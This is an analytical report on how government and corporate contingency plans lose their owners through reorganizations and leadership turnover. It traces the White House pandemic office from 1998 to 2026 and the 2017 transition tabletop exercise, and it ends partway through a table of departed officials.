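# How contingency plans lose their owners when governments and companies reorganize or change leaders

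## What it means to own a contingency plan

A contingency plan is an organization's plan for an event that may never happen. Governments keep such plans for pandemics, nuclear attack and the loss of their own headquarters. Companies keep them for power cuts and product recalls, and AI companies have begun to write them for AI systems that turn out to be dangerous. Most of these plans go unused for years, while the people who wrote them take other jobs and new leaders rename, merge or close the offices where they worked.

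Four US federal departments had developed joint plans for responding to biological outbreaks and attacks. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, counted 74 interagency exercises between 2009 and 2019 and found that the agencies did not routinely compare the results to identify recurring problems. Its sixteen recommendations all relied on two bodies, a Biodefense Steering Committee and a Biodefense Coordination Team, which a new national strategy eliminated in 2022. GAO closed all sixteen recommendations as no longer valid, noting that the bodies' responsibilities "were not transferred to another entity". The White House now leads biodefense as a whole, but a department could keep every plan and exercise report through these changes and still have no office to bring the recurring problems to.

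An AI fallback plan is a newer kind of contingency plan that sets out what a company or government intends to do if an AI system proves unsafe or its safeguards fail. A typical plan is to withdraw the model from use, much as a carmaker recalls a car with bad brakes, and move customers back to an older model. Someone needs the authority to order the switch, and the older model has to be in working order when it is needed.

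### Owners and custodians

The owner of a contingency plan is whoever has to make sure it would work, while the custodian is whoever holds the text. One office can be both, but holding the text is much easier than making sure the plan would work, and it is also easier for an inspector to check.

Medical Xpress (2012) reported that 92 percent of the 16,000 nursing homes in the United States met the federal rules on emergency planning. Inspectors then visited 24 homes that had been through disasters, pulled the files and interviewed the staff. At one of them, the emergency plan was in several boxes. We can infer little from 24 selected homes about how common the problem was, but the finding suggests that a high compliance rate may mostly measure whether plans have custodians, rather than owners.

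The National Archives is almost purely a custodian, since nobody expects an archivist to rehearse or launch a departed president's plans. According to Justice Connection's *What Does OLC's Opinion on the Presidential Records Act Mean*, an account by former government lawyers, the Archives has managed presidents' official records for nearly fifty years, and by law those records belonged to the public. Even that custody is now in dispute, because on April 1, 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. Under its reading, an outgoing president may treat the records as private property. Within days, according to the Daily Herald's *White House loosens rules for preserving presidential records*, the White House told its staff to follow a new policy that replaced the old requirements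 with discretionary guidelines. If the Office's reading holds, a new administration can't count on finding its predecessor's plans.

### The five duties of an owner

From here on, the owner of a plan means the person or office that does the following:

1. keeps the text current;
2. has the officials now in post practise it;
3. watches for the trigger, meaning the event or warning sign that should set the plan going;
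4. secures the staff and money that the plan needs;
5. convenes the people who must respond, or activates the response.

This report uses this working definition to judge the cases that follow. The list doesn't come from any single official text, but it is close to what the US government requires of its own departments for continuity plans, which are plans for keeping an agency working when it loses its building, staff or communications. The White House's *Directive on National Continuity Policy* (2007) required the head of each department to appoint a senior accountable official, budget for continuity, hold tests and training every year, and carry out the plan in a local emergency. The current detailed rules are in the *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote under a later presidential policy. These rules don't cover plans for fighting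 a particular emergency, such as a pandemic, so they are more useful as a model of ownership than as proof that any given plan has an owner.

Federal rules specify how to keep the plan current. The head of the organization or a deputy must sign it. Someone must review it every year and record the date, along with the name, title and contact details of the most senior reviewer and of an alternate, so an official who inherits the plan knows whom to call. A plan can still go out of date between yearly reviews. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide for states and localities, advises planners to consider a fresh review after a change in elected officials, personnel or organizational structure, the same events that separate plans from their owners. This extra review is optional, and a new governor's staff may have other priorities in their first month.

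Practice usually means an exercise. The cheapest form is the tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through their response to an invented crisis and somebody then writes an after-action report on what went wrong and what to fix. The second duty concerns the people who are in their jobs now, because those who attended an earlier exercise take most of its benefit with them when they leave the government. A plan can also be up to date but unknown to the people who must use it. FEDweek described an audit at the headquarters of the Energy Department, which had a current evacuation plan. The auditors interviewed 14 supervisors whose employees might need help getting out of the building, and 12 had never heard of the plan. Whoever maintained it had fulfilled only the first duty.

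Written rules are least able to capture the third duty, recognizing when to activate the plan. FEMA's directive requires every continuity plan to include triggers for activation, with a decision matrix for emergencies that come with and without warning, during and outside office hours. But someone still has to watch for those triggers. The 2007 directive required continuity planners to assume they would get no warning, which is sensible for a surprise attack because the attack itself is easy to notice. A pandemic, however, begins with a few odd reports from somewhere else, and an official has to decide on poor evidence that this is the event the plan was for, knowing that a wrong call would probably damage their reputation.

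Plans probably fail more often for lack of staff or money. A department's continuity officials must include the program in the yearly budget request, and under the same directive the department's second-in-command must meet the senior continuity official at least once a quarter. An office can have full legal responsibility for this work and still be unable to do it, as GAO's *Continuity of the Federal Government in a Critical National Emergency* (1978) found of the agency that then coordinated such plans.

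Finally, someone has to activate the plan. Ordinary federal office buildings have the simplest arrangement. At all 20 facilities GAO selected for a review, one designated official both maintains the emergency plan and starts the evacuation. Larger plans tend to be less clear about who does this. FEMA's planning guide gives "The EOC is then activated" as an example of a bad sentence (an EOC is an emergency operations center), and its better version names the emergency manager as the person who activates it. In an emergency, a plan full of sentences like the first leaves each official waiting for someone else to act.

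One person need not perform all five duties. The federal directive divides them among a Continuity Coordinator, who represents the program to the department's leaders and gets it into the budget; a Continuity Program Manager, who runs it day to day; and a "Mission Owner" for each function the department must keep going. Sharing works as long as each duty is assigned to a named person. It is therefore useful to ask which of the five duties somebody in office is performing for a given plan, and often it will be only two or three.

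### Who holds plans in the American government

Many of these plans belong, or once belonged, to the National Security Council (NSC). Congress created it in 1947 to advise the president and, as the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* explains, to integrate domestic, foreign and military policy across departments. The name refers both to the council itself, a committee of the president and the most senior officials, and to the White House staff that works for it under the national security adviser. The staff is divided into directorates, each led by a senior director and responsible for one subject or region. The departments have most of the people, money and supplies, so a plan that needs several of them to act together tends to end up with an NSC directorate, which can call a meeting but has no hospitals or troops of its own.

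The law settles little of this. It names certain members of the National Security Council, and the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025) lists them: the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and energy, and the director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR), the White House pandemic office that Congress created in 2022. Each president arranges most of the rest. President Trump signed the 2025 memorandum on January 20, his first day back in office, and in it he revoked the version that President Biden had issued in February 2021. The Congressional Research Service (2017) noted of an earlier Trump memorandum, signed eight days into his first term, that previous administrations had also issued theirs early. Some Biden-era committees survived for a while by default, because the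 2025 memorandum let them continue until the national security adviser renewed or discontinued them.

An office that a president created lasts only as long as presidents want it. The White House can close an NSC directorate, or merge it into another, without a vote in Congress. An office that Congress created by statute is better protected, because only another statute can abolish it. But a president can still leave it without a director or with hardly any staff, and then nobody performs the duties that the law assigns to it.

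Who holds a post matters as much as where it sits in the organization. Political appointees are officials chosen by an administration, and they normally leave with it or earlier. Career officials are permanent employees who normally stay when the president changes. The NSC staff also relies on people borrowed from departments and other government bodies for a fixed period, after which they return. These differences make it hard to give a plan an owner who has authority and will also stay. The federal continuity rules require a coordinator of at least assistant secretary rank, for good reason, since a junior official can't win a budget fight. But political appointees hold most posts at that rank. An official senior enough to secure the money is therefore quite likely to leave within a few years, and the career official who remembers the last exercise may have trouble getting a meeting.

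### How a plan loses its owner

A plan can lose its owner when a reorganization changes which offices exist and what each is responsible for. Sometimes the office disappears, as the two biodefense bodies did in 2022. More often its duties pass to a larger office that has other work, as when the White House folded its pandemic directorate into a broader one in 2018. Those who defend such mergers argue that a combined office avoids duplication and can put more people on a problem, and they may be right in some cases. The plan still has an owner if someone in the merged office performs each of the five duties. Watching for the trigger seems especially easy to lose, since it produces nothing visible in a normal year and the office's other work always has deadlines.

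The other way a plan loses its owner is turnover, when the office keeps its name and formal responsibilities but the people who knew the plan leave. The largest turnover comes when a new president takes office, but departures continue throughout a term. *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (Slattery, Pamuk and Landay, 2026) reported that the senior director for Europe and Russia was about to leave in June 2026; a White House official explained that his loan from a government university was running out. Two months later, *White House national security official to depart administration* (Slattery, 2026) reported that a deputy national security adviser was also leaving. Neither report mentions a contingency plan, and there is no reason to think that one went missing, but they show how ordinary such departures are. In the first case, a senior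 post changed hands because a loan was ending.

After a reorganization, outsiders can usually see a memorandum or a new chart, and a congressional committee can ask where a given duty went. After turnover, the chart looks the same. The successor may have the plan in a safe and not know to open it, and the only reliable way to find out is to ask them about it or run an exercise. Reorganization and turnover also tend to happen together, because a new president replaces the staff and reorganizes in the same few weeks.

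The reverse failure also occurs, when a plan stays in force but the new leaders do not know of it. It arises because American presidential directives do not lapse when the president leaves, which surprises many people. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order*, an opinion of January 2000, holds that directives and executive orders both remain effective after a change of administration until a president takes further action, unless the text specifies otherwise. This is usually useful. The presidential policy behind the federal continuity rules dates from July 2016 and was still the basis for the directive that FEMA issued in August 2024, two changes of president later. An office was responsible for turning that policy into requirements and collecting monthly reports on them.

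Without such an office, the same rule can bind an administration to standing orders that no senior official in it has read. These orders may give emergency powers to the holder of some post or assign a task to a department. President Eisenhower's letters appointing private citizens to standby emergency posts are an unusually stark example of this problem. If everyone has forgotten a plan, officials will probably do nothing or improvise, but if it is still in force and only a few people lower down remember it, they may lawfully start to carry it out while the new leaders are giving orders that contradict it.

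## The White House pandemic office, 1998 to 2026

A White House post or office devoted to pandemics and biological attacks has existed for a little more than half the time since 1998. Administrations of both parties have closed it, usually soon after new leaders arrived, and have brought it back after an outbreak or an attack.

| When | What changed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | President Clinton's NSC staff gains a health security adviser | HIV, and a new view of disease as a security problem |
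| 2001 | The Bush administration abolishes the post | Change of president |
| By November 2002 | Bush sets up a biodefense office | The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters |
| 2009 | The Obama administration splits the work between two NSC teams | Change of president |
| 2016 (some accounts differ) | Obama creates an NSC directorate | Ebola in West Africa |
| May to July 2018 | John Bolton merges it into a larger directorate | New national security adviser, smaller NSC |
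| January 2021 | President Biden restores it | COVID-19 and a change of president |
| 2022 and 2023 | Congress creates OPPR by law, and the White House opens it | COVID-19 |
| January to July 2025 | OPPR's staff and the NSC's senior biosecurity official leave | Change of president, then departures |
| July 2026 | The White House appoints one official to OPPR and one to the NSC | Several outbreaks at once |

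### From one adviser to a directorate

Kenneth Bernard, a physician and epidemiologist, held the first of these posts. He served on Clinton's NSC staff from August 1998 to January 2001, according to his official biography at the Defense Science Board (2023), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The Clinton administration was the first to formally recognize preparing for disease as a national security problem, according to Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in Government Executive's *Ebola Returns Just as the White House Loses Its Top Biodefense Expert*. At that stage, only one person was dedicated to the work.

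The incoming Bush administration abolished the post. Bernard told PBS NewsHour in March 2020 that each new foreign policy chief tended to decide that the subject was a health issue and send it to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). He added that nobody would have closed the NSC's Russia office because a new adviser took no interest in Russia. Bernard lost his own office that way, so he may not be impartial, but critics gave much the same explanation for what happened in 2018.

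After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, the Bush White House reopened the office. The date is slightly uncertain because FactCheck.org's *Dems Misconstrue Trump Budget Remarks* (2020) puts the reopening a year after the closure, but according to his biography, Bernard became senior director for biodefense in November 2002, almost two years after he left the NSC. The new office had five people and belonged to the Homeland Security Council, a White House body separate from the NSC.

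Bernard's work there covered several of the duties of a plan owner. Government Executive's *Kenneth W. Bernard*, a profile from February 2004, describes him stockpiling drugs and medical supplies, putting air monitors in cities to detect biological and chemical agents, and reviewing the country's entire biodefense for gaps. He also saw that the departments had to carry out whatever the White House office decided, so he had to "foster ownership of policy" among them. The staff also wrote plans. In 2005 and 2006 a director on the same council, Dr. Hatchett, was a principal author of the government's implementation plan for pandemic influenza, according to his biography at CISAC, a security research center at Stanford.

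The Obama administration closed this office too. Bernard says it did so because no big epidemic was imminent and the subject didn't look important for national security. Lucas (2020), in *The Truth About the Charge That Trump 'Eliminated' White House Pandemic Office*, cites the Washington Post for the 2009 date. The word "closed" can be disputed, as it can for 2018, because Government Executive reported that two other NSC teams divided the office's work, one responsible for resilience and the other for weapons of mass destruction.

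The Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed the weakness of that arrangement. Just Security's *Lessons Ignored* recounts that in 2014 several parts of the NSC each held a piece of the American response and none could see all of it. In October Obama appointed Ron Klain, a Democratic political operative, to lead the response. After the epidemic, Obama made this central leadership permanent as the Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense, with Beth Cameron as its first senior director.

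Accounts disagree about when the directorate began. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* gives 2014, FactCheck.org gives 2016, and J. Stephen Morrison's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House* (2018) gives the fall of 2016. The 2014 date is hard to reconcile with Klain's recollection that Obama created the team after West Africa had defeated Ebola in 2015. If the fall of 2016 is right, the directorate was a few months old when President Trump took office and lasted less than two years. It never had to manage a pandemic, so its admirers and critics are guessing about how it would have performed.

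### The 2018 merger

Trump kept the directorate at first. In April 2017 he appointed Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who had run the government's malaria program under Bush and Obama, to lead it. Ziemer reported to the national security adviser, H.R. McMaster, and to the homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert. Bossert was also the designated coordinator of the American response to a biological crisis.

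All three left within about a month. John Bolton took over from McMaster and announced plans to streamline the NSC. Bossert resigned in April 2018, the day after Bolton started, and Bolton had reportedly forced him out. The Portland Press Herald and Williams's *Head of Global Health Security Ousted from White House* both reported that Ziemer's last day was May 8, the day Congo's latest Ebola outbreak became official. Stephen Morrison dates the dismissal to May 9. An NSC spokesman said that Ziemer had left "on the warmest terms", but someone familiar with the reorganization told the Press Herald that he had fought to keep his team together and failed. The White House did not replace him.

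Ziemer's staff stayed in the building, but two of them moved to a unit for weapons of mass destruction, and a third position went to the unit for international organizations. Andrea Hall, the senior director for weapons of mass destruction and biodefense, took over the national biodefense strategy that Ziemer had been preparing, which was already more than a year overdue. She had worked in the office next to his, and even Inglesby, who thought the change dangerous, called her "a great person for that job". Her staff now included Luciana Borio, an infectious disease doctor who had run epidemic responses at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The day before Ziemer's exit became public, Borio had told a symposium that pandemic flu was the country's leading health security threat and that she feared the country wasn't ready.

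The reorganization continued in July, when Tim Morrison took charge of a single directorate for counterproliferation and biodefense. It combined three earlier directorates, which had covered arms control and nonproliferation, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and biodefense.

After the merger, Tim Morrison's team was clearly responsible for keeping documents current, at least for the biodefense strategy, which it completed in 2018 along with a presidential memorandum for carrying it out. The strategy was not a response plan like the 2016 pandemic playbook, but the team was writing and revising policy. There is less evidence that it practiced carrying out plans. Morrison's March 2020 defense of the merger, *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*, lists what the team did but mentions no exercises.

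Borio and her colleagues could still watch for the trigger, but they now had to bring any warning to a senior director who was also responsible for nuclear and chemical weapons and who had to choose which warnings to take to Bolton. The White House's funding requests were mixed. In the week Ziemer left, it asked Congress to cancel $252 million left over from the Ebola emergency, but its budget for the next year added $51 million for an international program against outbreaks. An administration official, speaking anonymously, conceded that pandemic preparedness was one priority among many and told reporters, "We lost a little bit of the leadership, but the expertise remains."

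Only the duty of convening the response had no obvious holder. Bossert had held it as homeland security adviser, and a series of people followed him in that post. FactCheck.org pointed out that Trump gave the adviser at the time, Julia Nesheiwat, no role on the coronavirus task force he announced on January 29, 2020. In 2018, Cameron and Stephen Morrison had both warned that it was unclear which senior official would take charge in a dangerous outbreak. The task force's membership suggests that the White House decided this only once the virus was spreading.

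### The dispute over the merger

Both sides agree that the specialists kept their jobs and that the senior post devoted to their subject disappeared. They disagree about how much that post had mattered.

Cameron made the critics' case in a March 2020 Washington Post essay headlined "I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it." She acknowledged that biological experts remained in the White House, but objected that closing the directorate had left "an unclear structure and strategy" for coordinating preparedness and response. Just Security's essay argued that the remaining experts were highly capable but, because of their rank, had little means of reaching the people who made decisions.

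Inglesby feared that Hall's team would have too little time for epidemics because it also had to think about North Korea and Iran. Klain expected the merged team to focus more on deliberate attacks, which are closer to a weapons directorate's other work, and to neglect natural outbreaks, which are more common. Stephen Morrison worried that in another outbreak like Ebola, Trump would have no senior official at hand to urge him, on public health grounds, to let health workers and travelers keep moving.

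Critics raised these objections before the pandemic, most of them in May and June 2018. In November 2019, shortly before anyone knew of the new coronavirus, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended restoring the directorate under a senior leader.

Tim Morrison defended the merger by arguing that the combined directorate was stronger "because related expertise could be commingled". Biological weapons and natural epidemics call for some of the same knowledge. He also told Lucas that the merger had removed layers from the reporting chain and that no staff member had lost a position. The claim about layers has some merit, because Ziemer had answered to two separate advisers. Morrison also cited his team's work, which included finishing the biodefense strategy, drafting an executive order on modernizing flu vaccines and coordinating American help against Ebola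 in Congo. Bolton wrote on Twitter that global health had "remained a top NSC priority" and that the expert team had been critical to handling that Ebola outbreak.

The other part of the defense concerns the size of the NSC. By 2015 its staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years, to nearly 400 people. Morrison noted that former defense secretary Robert Gates, congressional committees and some of Obama's own officials had thought it too large and too involved in operations that belonged to the departments. This complaint was serious and had support in both parties, but it does little to explain this merger. If every specialist kept a position, as Morrison said, the merger saved roughly one position, a rear admiral's. The better argument for it is that a national security adviser can supervise a few senior directors more closely than many. That is a reasonable way to run an office, but it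 leaves some subjects without their own senior director, which was the critics' objection.

NSC spokesman John Ullyot told the Washington Post that the reorganization had eliminated "no director-level positions". Directors rank below senior directors on the NSC staff, so the statement can be true without covering the post that Ziemer had held.

Anthony Fauci, then director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, was closer to neutral, though he was working on the government's response and had reasons to be tactful. At a House hearing on March 11, 2020, Connolly, a Democratic congressman, asked him whether dismantling the office had been a mistake. Fauci said he "wouldn't necessarily characterize it as a mistake". He added that he had worked very well with the office and that "It would be nice if the office was still there."

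The Washington Post's Fact Checker column examined the dispute and declined to rule on it. In the passage Lucas quotes, it described "dueling narratives here, neither entirely incorrect": Bolton had folded the office into another, so people could fairly say he had eliminated it, but the staff slots survived and the mission remained a priority, at least initially. FactCheck.org also took no position on whether the merger was a mistake. It corrected the Democratic National Committee, which had circulated a video of Trump defending "some of the people we cut" as proof that he knew about the pandemic office. Trump was answering a reporter's question about proposed budget cuts at health agencies, and the NSC hadn't come up.

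Trump's answer in that video is the plainest statement of a view he repeated four years later. He said he didn't like having thousands of people around when he didn't need them, and that "When we need them, we can get them back very quickly." This may well be true of nurses and laboratory technicians, but it is less convincing for the official whose job is to notice that they are needed.

### What a separate directorate could have changed in early 2020

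Cameron also wrote that eliminating the office had contributed to the government's "sluggish domestic response" to COVID-19. NTI, the nonproliferation group where she then worked, repeated the claim.

The best support for her claim is an episode from 2014. Several governors had begun to quarantine medical workers returning from West Africa against their will, because the federal government had no settled policy on screening travelers. After Klain took over, officials routed everyone from the affected countries through five airports, screened them on arrival and put them in touch with local health departments for 21 days of monitoring. The Federal Aviation Administration had to bring in the airlines, the Department of Homeland Security could trace where travelers had started, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) arranged the health checks. Someone at the White House could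 order all of them to do this, which no single department had the power to do.

The government had similar problems in early 2020. *How Trump Lost Control of Coronavirus* (Goddard, 2020) quotes a Washington Post report of intense feuding between the CDC and the preparedness office at HHS. A senior director with the president's backing could perhaps have settled some of it. HHS can lead its own agencies, but it can't give orders to other departments, and in this case two of its own offices were fighting each other. This weakens the argument James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation made to Lucas, that the NSC would have a minor role in a pandemic anyway because HHS takes the lead.

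The timing fits Cameron's claim less well. On March 20, 2020, Bernard said that the government could have taken its recent measures a month or a month and a half sooner, including buying protective equipment and ventilators and preparing hospitals for a surge. That puts the lost time mainly in February, when the White House already had a task force that could bring the departments together. The failure Bernard described was in that group's priorities. He thought officials had spent most of the time gained by restricting travel from China on borders, and too little on preparing for a virus that was bound to arrive.

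A separate directorate might still have helped. Its senior director could have convened the departments in the first weeks of January, before there was a task force, and pressed for masks and ventilators while others were talking about flights. But a senior director advises the national security adviser, who advises the president, and TIME recalled that Trump claimed, as the pandemic widened, that the virus would "go away without a vaccine". Under a president with that view, I would expect a senior director to gain some days, possibly a few weeks, on work that didn't need presidential approval.

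The 2009 flu pandemic is the obvious comparison, since the Obama administration had no separate directorate either. The two teams that had divided up the biodefense work shared responsibility for epidemics on the NSC staff. The 2009 response doesn't show that a separate office is unnecessary, because the virus was much milder than COVID-19 and manufacturers already knew how to make flu vaccines. The old office may also have still been operating when the virus appeared that spring, since neither Bernard nor Lucas gives the month it closed. In addition, the new administration had inherited a plan for pandemic flu, which the Bush biodefense staff had written only about three years before. The White House had no such plan for Ebola in 2014, and it took months to organize its response, under the same president and with the work still divided.

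That history partly supports Cameron's claim. A dedicated office probably makes the first weeks of an unfamiliar outbreak less chaotic, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have prevented most of what went wrong in 2020.

### An office created by law

By March 2020, Representatives Connolly and Steve Chabot, a Republican, had introduced a bill that would have required the president to set up an interagency council on global health security. An NSC official of at least senior director rank would have chaired it.

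Biden signed an executive order restoring the directorate on his first day in office, before Congress had settled on a new arrangement (Jacobson, 2021, *Biden restores White House office for global health security*). Cameron, who had once led the directorate, returned to rebuild it. A later adviser could have dissolved it again, as Bolton had. Congress tried to prevent that in 2022 by creating OPPR in the PREVENT Pandemics Act.

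The White House opened the office in July 2023. According to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office*, it took over the work of the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox, and Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, became its first director on August 7. HSToday noted that Friedrichs was also the NSC's senior director for global health security and biodefense. Responsibility was unusually clear because one person held both the post that Congress had created and the one that presidents repeatedly abolished.

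Accounts of the office's size differ. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 employees in 2024, and TIME counted 18 people in January 2025, 14 of them career staff. Nikki Romanik, its former deputy director, wrote in Think Global Health of more than 20 experts. The figures may differ partly because each source counted people on loan from other agencies differently. By any of these counts the office was small, and it cost only about $2 million to run in 2024. Biden had asked Congress for $6.2 million to expand it.

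With that money, the office did most of what a plan owner does. During the bird flu outbreak in dairy cattle, it set up a response team across several departments and worked with states to test more milk. It also oversaw payments to drug companies for millions of extra doses of bird flu vaccine and wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks. Romanik also credits it with replenishing the national stockpile, although she helped build the office and has an interest in its reputation.

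In an interview with TIME in April 2024, Trump called the pandemic office a "way of giving out pork" and said he would probably disband it, "because I think we've learned a lot and we can mobilize." TIME pointed out that the law now prevented him from disbanding it by himself, but not from leaving it without money or leaders.

The office began to empty before Trump had done anything. Friedrichs and Romanik were political appointees and left with Biden. Several career staff left at the same time because their assignments to the White House were temporary. The law hadn't addressed this weakness, though the office needed the career officials' institutional memory. Trump's administration inherited six people, by Romanik's count, and all had left by the end of June 2025.

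Gerald Parker never formally became OPPR's director, although CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office* reported in February 2025 that Trump had chosen him to run it. Infectious disease experts were relieved by the choice, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025). Parker, a veterinarian who had commanded the Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases, served as the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, and he and a small team covered the subject for the whole White House. He resigned in July. The blogger hogvet51, in *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*, quotes the STAT article's reporter, Katherine Eban, as writing that OPPR then had "no leader and zero staff" and that Parker's directorate was down to one part-time staff member.

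OPPR stayed empty for about a year and had no director for almost a year and a half. Throughout, the law creating it remained in force, and the director's position still formally carried a seat on the National Security Council. Romanik argued, perhaps correctly, that the administration was neglecting a legal obligation to maintain the office, but her complaint did not get it staffed.

### Two appointments in July 2026

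The White House began to restaff in early July 2026, when it was facing a record-breaking measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship, and an Ebola outbreak in Congo that was on course to become the largest ever recorded. Sara Brenner, a physician who had been second in command at the FDA, came on loan from HHS to lead OPPR. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked extensively on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse.

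Former officials who spoke to NOTUS questioned whether the office had enough staff, though they had few doubts about the people working there. One said that Idowu could "do the work of two or three", but another said that nobody could run such an office "as an army of one". Brenner's closeness to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also seemed to be an advantage that a larger staff might have lacked. One former official took her appointment as a sign that the administration wanted someone it trusted in the job.

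According to a White House spokesperson, the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions", in partnership with the agencies, to cover both global and domestic needs. Brenner was there to assist with the response to the current outbreaks. Even with OPPR empty, the government still had people to do this work, and the three councils together have more staff than OPPR ever had. But the statement names no official who would act first. The arrangement resembles the one in 2009, with one more body sharing the work.

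It also wasn't clear which plan officials were using. The Biden-era staff had handed OPPR's playbook to the NSC in 2025, and one former official believed the new staff had taken it out but didn't know whether they were following it. In July 2026 American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that often criticizes the administration, filed requests for the government's pandemic plans and biological incident playbook. The group said it did so because officials had reportedly departed from earlier playbooks and released little about what had replaced them.

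The outbreaks were a small test of Trump's belief that the government can mobilize when it needs to. The White House found two experienced people within the same presidency, which hadn't happened after 2018. The law may deserve some credit, since the director's post still existed. But the White House appointed Idowu and Brenner after the outbreaks had begun, and they had to start by choosing which parts of the job to leave undone.

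Work that has no emergency behind it is harder to recover in this way. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order pausing "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The order gave the White House science office deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days to issue new rules for researchers. By July 2026 the office still hadn't issued them. A former official told NOTUS this was because the people who work on these issues at the NSC and the science office "keep turning over". This is one anonymous opinion, and disagreement over which experiments to restrict could also have caused the delay. But under Biden, moving such policies through the departments had been part of OPPR's job, and for most of the delay OPPR had nobody to do it.

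*Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker by the health policy organization KFF, still listed Brenner as OPPR's director on November 10, 2026. She had been the only person on the office's staff in July. On November 30 the administration made her acting commissioner of the FDA, a role that can typically be held for 210 days, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints 'MAHA mom' to top FDA post*. The Associated Press story *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (ABC News, 2026) names no successor at OPPR and leaves open whether she will try to do both jobs.

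## The January 2017 transition exercise

Before the pandemic directorate was merged, the Obama administration tried to explain to its successors in person what they would have to do in a pandemic. On Friday, January 13, 2017, a week before the inauguration, at least 30 of Donald Trump's future Cabinet members and aides met with the outgoing team for about three hours in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the White House. They held a tabletop exercise in which one of the invented crises was an influenza pandemic. Much of what the public knows about the meeting comes from Politico's *Before Trump’s inauguration, a warning* (2020), for which reporters obtained the documents and spoke to more than a dozen attendees.

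The law required the outgoing administration to hold the January 2017 exercise. The *Edward "Ted" Kaufman and Michael Leavitt Presidential Transitions Improvements Act of 2015*, which became law in March 2016, requires the president to set up a White House transition council at least six months before a presidential election. One of the council's three duties is to "prepare and host interagency emergency preparedness and response exercises". Obama repeated the requirement in an executive order in the spring of 2016.

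The January 2017 exercise was modeled on one that George W. Bush's staff had run for Obama's incoming team. That earlier exercise, which Inside Defense reported on January 13, 2009, dealt with homemade bombs in American cities. Bush had gone through a rushed transition and then the September 11 attacks in his first year, and he wanted his successor to have a better start. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that helps candidates and agencies prepare for transitions, later urged Congress to write the practice into law.

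### What the incoming team heard

Each incoming official sat beside the Obama official whose job was closest to theirs, with a binder of unclassified material. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, led the discussion, and Tom Bossert, her incoming successor, acted as a sort of co-chair. The stated purpose was to "familiarize" the new team with how the government manages domestic emergencies and keeps running through them. In practice that meant explaining which legal powers they would have and what each agency could do.

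The law left the choice of emergencies to the White House. Monaco wrote in 2020 that she included a pandemic because she believed a new infectious disease was likely to be one of the gravest risks the administration would face. In her scenario, H9N2 influenza had spread to cities such as London and Seoul. Some countries were banning travel, and patients were overwhelming health systems in Asia. Health officials warned that it might become the worst influenza pandemic since 1918, and then cases appeared in California and Texas. Monaco's own account also includes broken supply chains, falling share prices and a vaccine that was many months away.

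The briefers told Trump's team to expect shortages of ventilators, antiviral drugs and other medical essentials, and called a coordinated national response "paramount". Both warnings were good. Bernard thought the government bought ventilators, among other things, too late in 2020.

But influenza was only one of four subjects that afternoon. The group also reviewed the response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012, discussed a cyber incident, and worked through a hypothetical terrorist attack in which a group of US citizens bombed a sporting event, shot at the crowd and took a dozen hostages. An even split would have given the pandemic about 45 minutes. The binder also covered laws unrelated to influenza, such as the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The pandemic scenario became the famous part of the meeting only after a real pandemic had begun. The White House's *Readout of the Principal-Level Transition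 Exercise*, published at the time, mentions only "a number of response scenarios" and doesn't single out disease.

Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, attended. He could see why such exercises might be useful, but he found this one very theoretical, with a huge amount of information to take in. "There's no briefing that can prepare you for a worldwide pandemic," he told Politico. Nobody learns to run a pandemic response in 45 minutes, but the organizers had a more modest aim. An official who remembers only that ventilators will run short, and which department buys them, can start asking about ventilators a few weeks sooner. It is doubtful that many people left remembering even that. Several current and former Trump officials told Politico that they recalled little of the briefing, as did David Shulkin, an Obama appointee whom Trump had nominated as secretary of veterans affairs.

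Poor relations between the two teams probably made the exercise less useful. Some of the nominees had barely spoken to the people they were replacing. Until that day, Rex Tillerson, the incoming secretary of state, had not met the State Department's representative in person since being selected a month earlier. Several agencies sent their second-in-command, partly because Obama aides expected some of Trump's people not to come. One former Obama official said that some of those who did come had called the exercise stupid and asked why they needed to be there. Obama's former aides gave these accounts while attacking Trump's handling of COVID-19, so they had a motive to make his team look careless. But they credited Bossert with trying to take the exercise seriously, and they also gave credit to Rick Perry, the incoming energy secretary, who got along very well with the man he was replacing.

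### Who was left by March 2020

When Politico published its account on March 16, 2020, about two-thirds of the Trump representatives who attended had left the administration. The table lists some of the more important departures.

| Participant | Post under Trump | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Flynn | National security adviser | February 2017 |
| Sean Spicer | Press secretary | Mid-2017 |
| Reince Priebus | White House chief of staff | July 2017 |
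| Tom Price | Secretary of health and human services | September 2017 |
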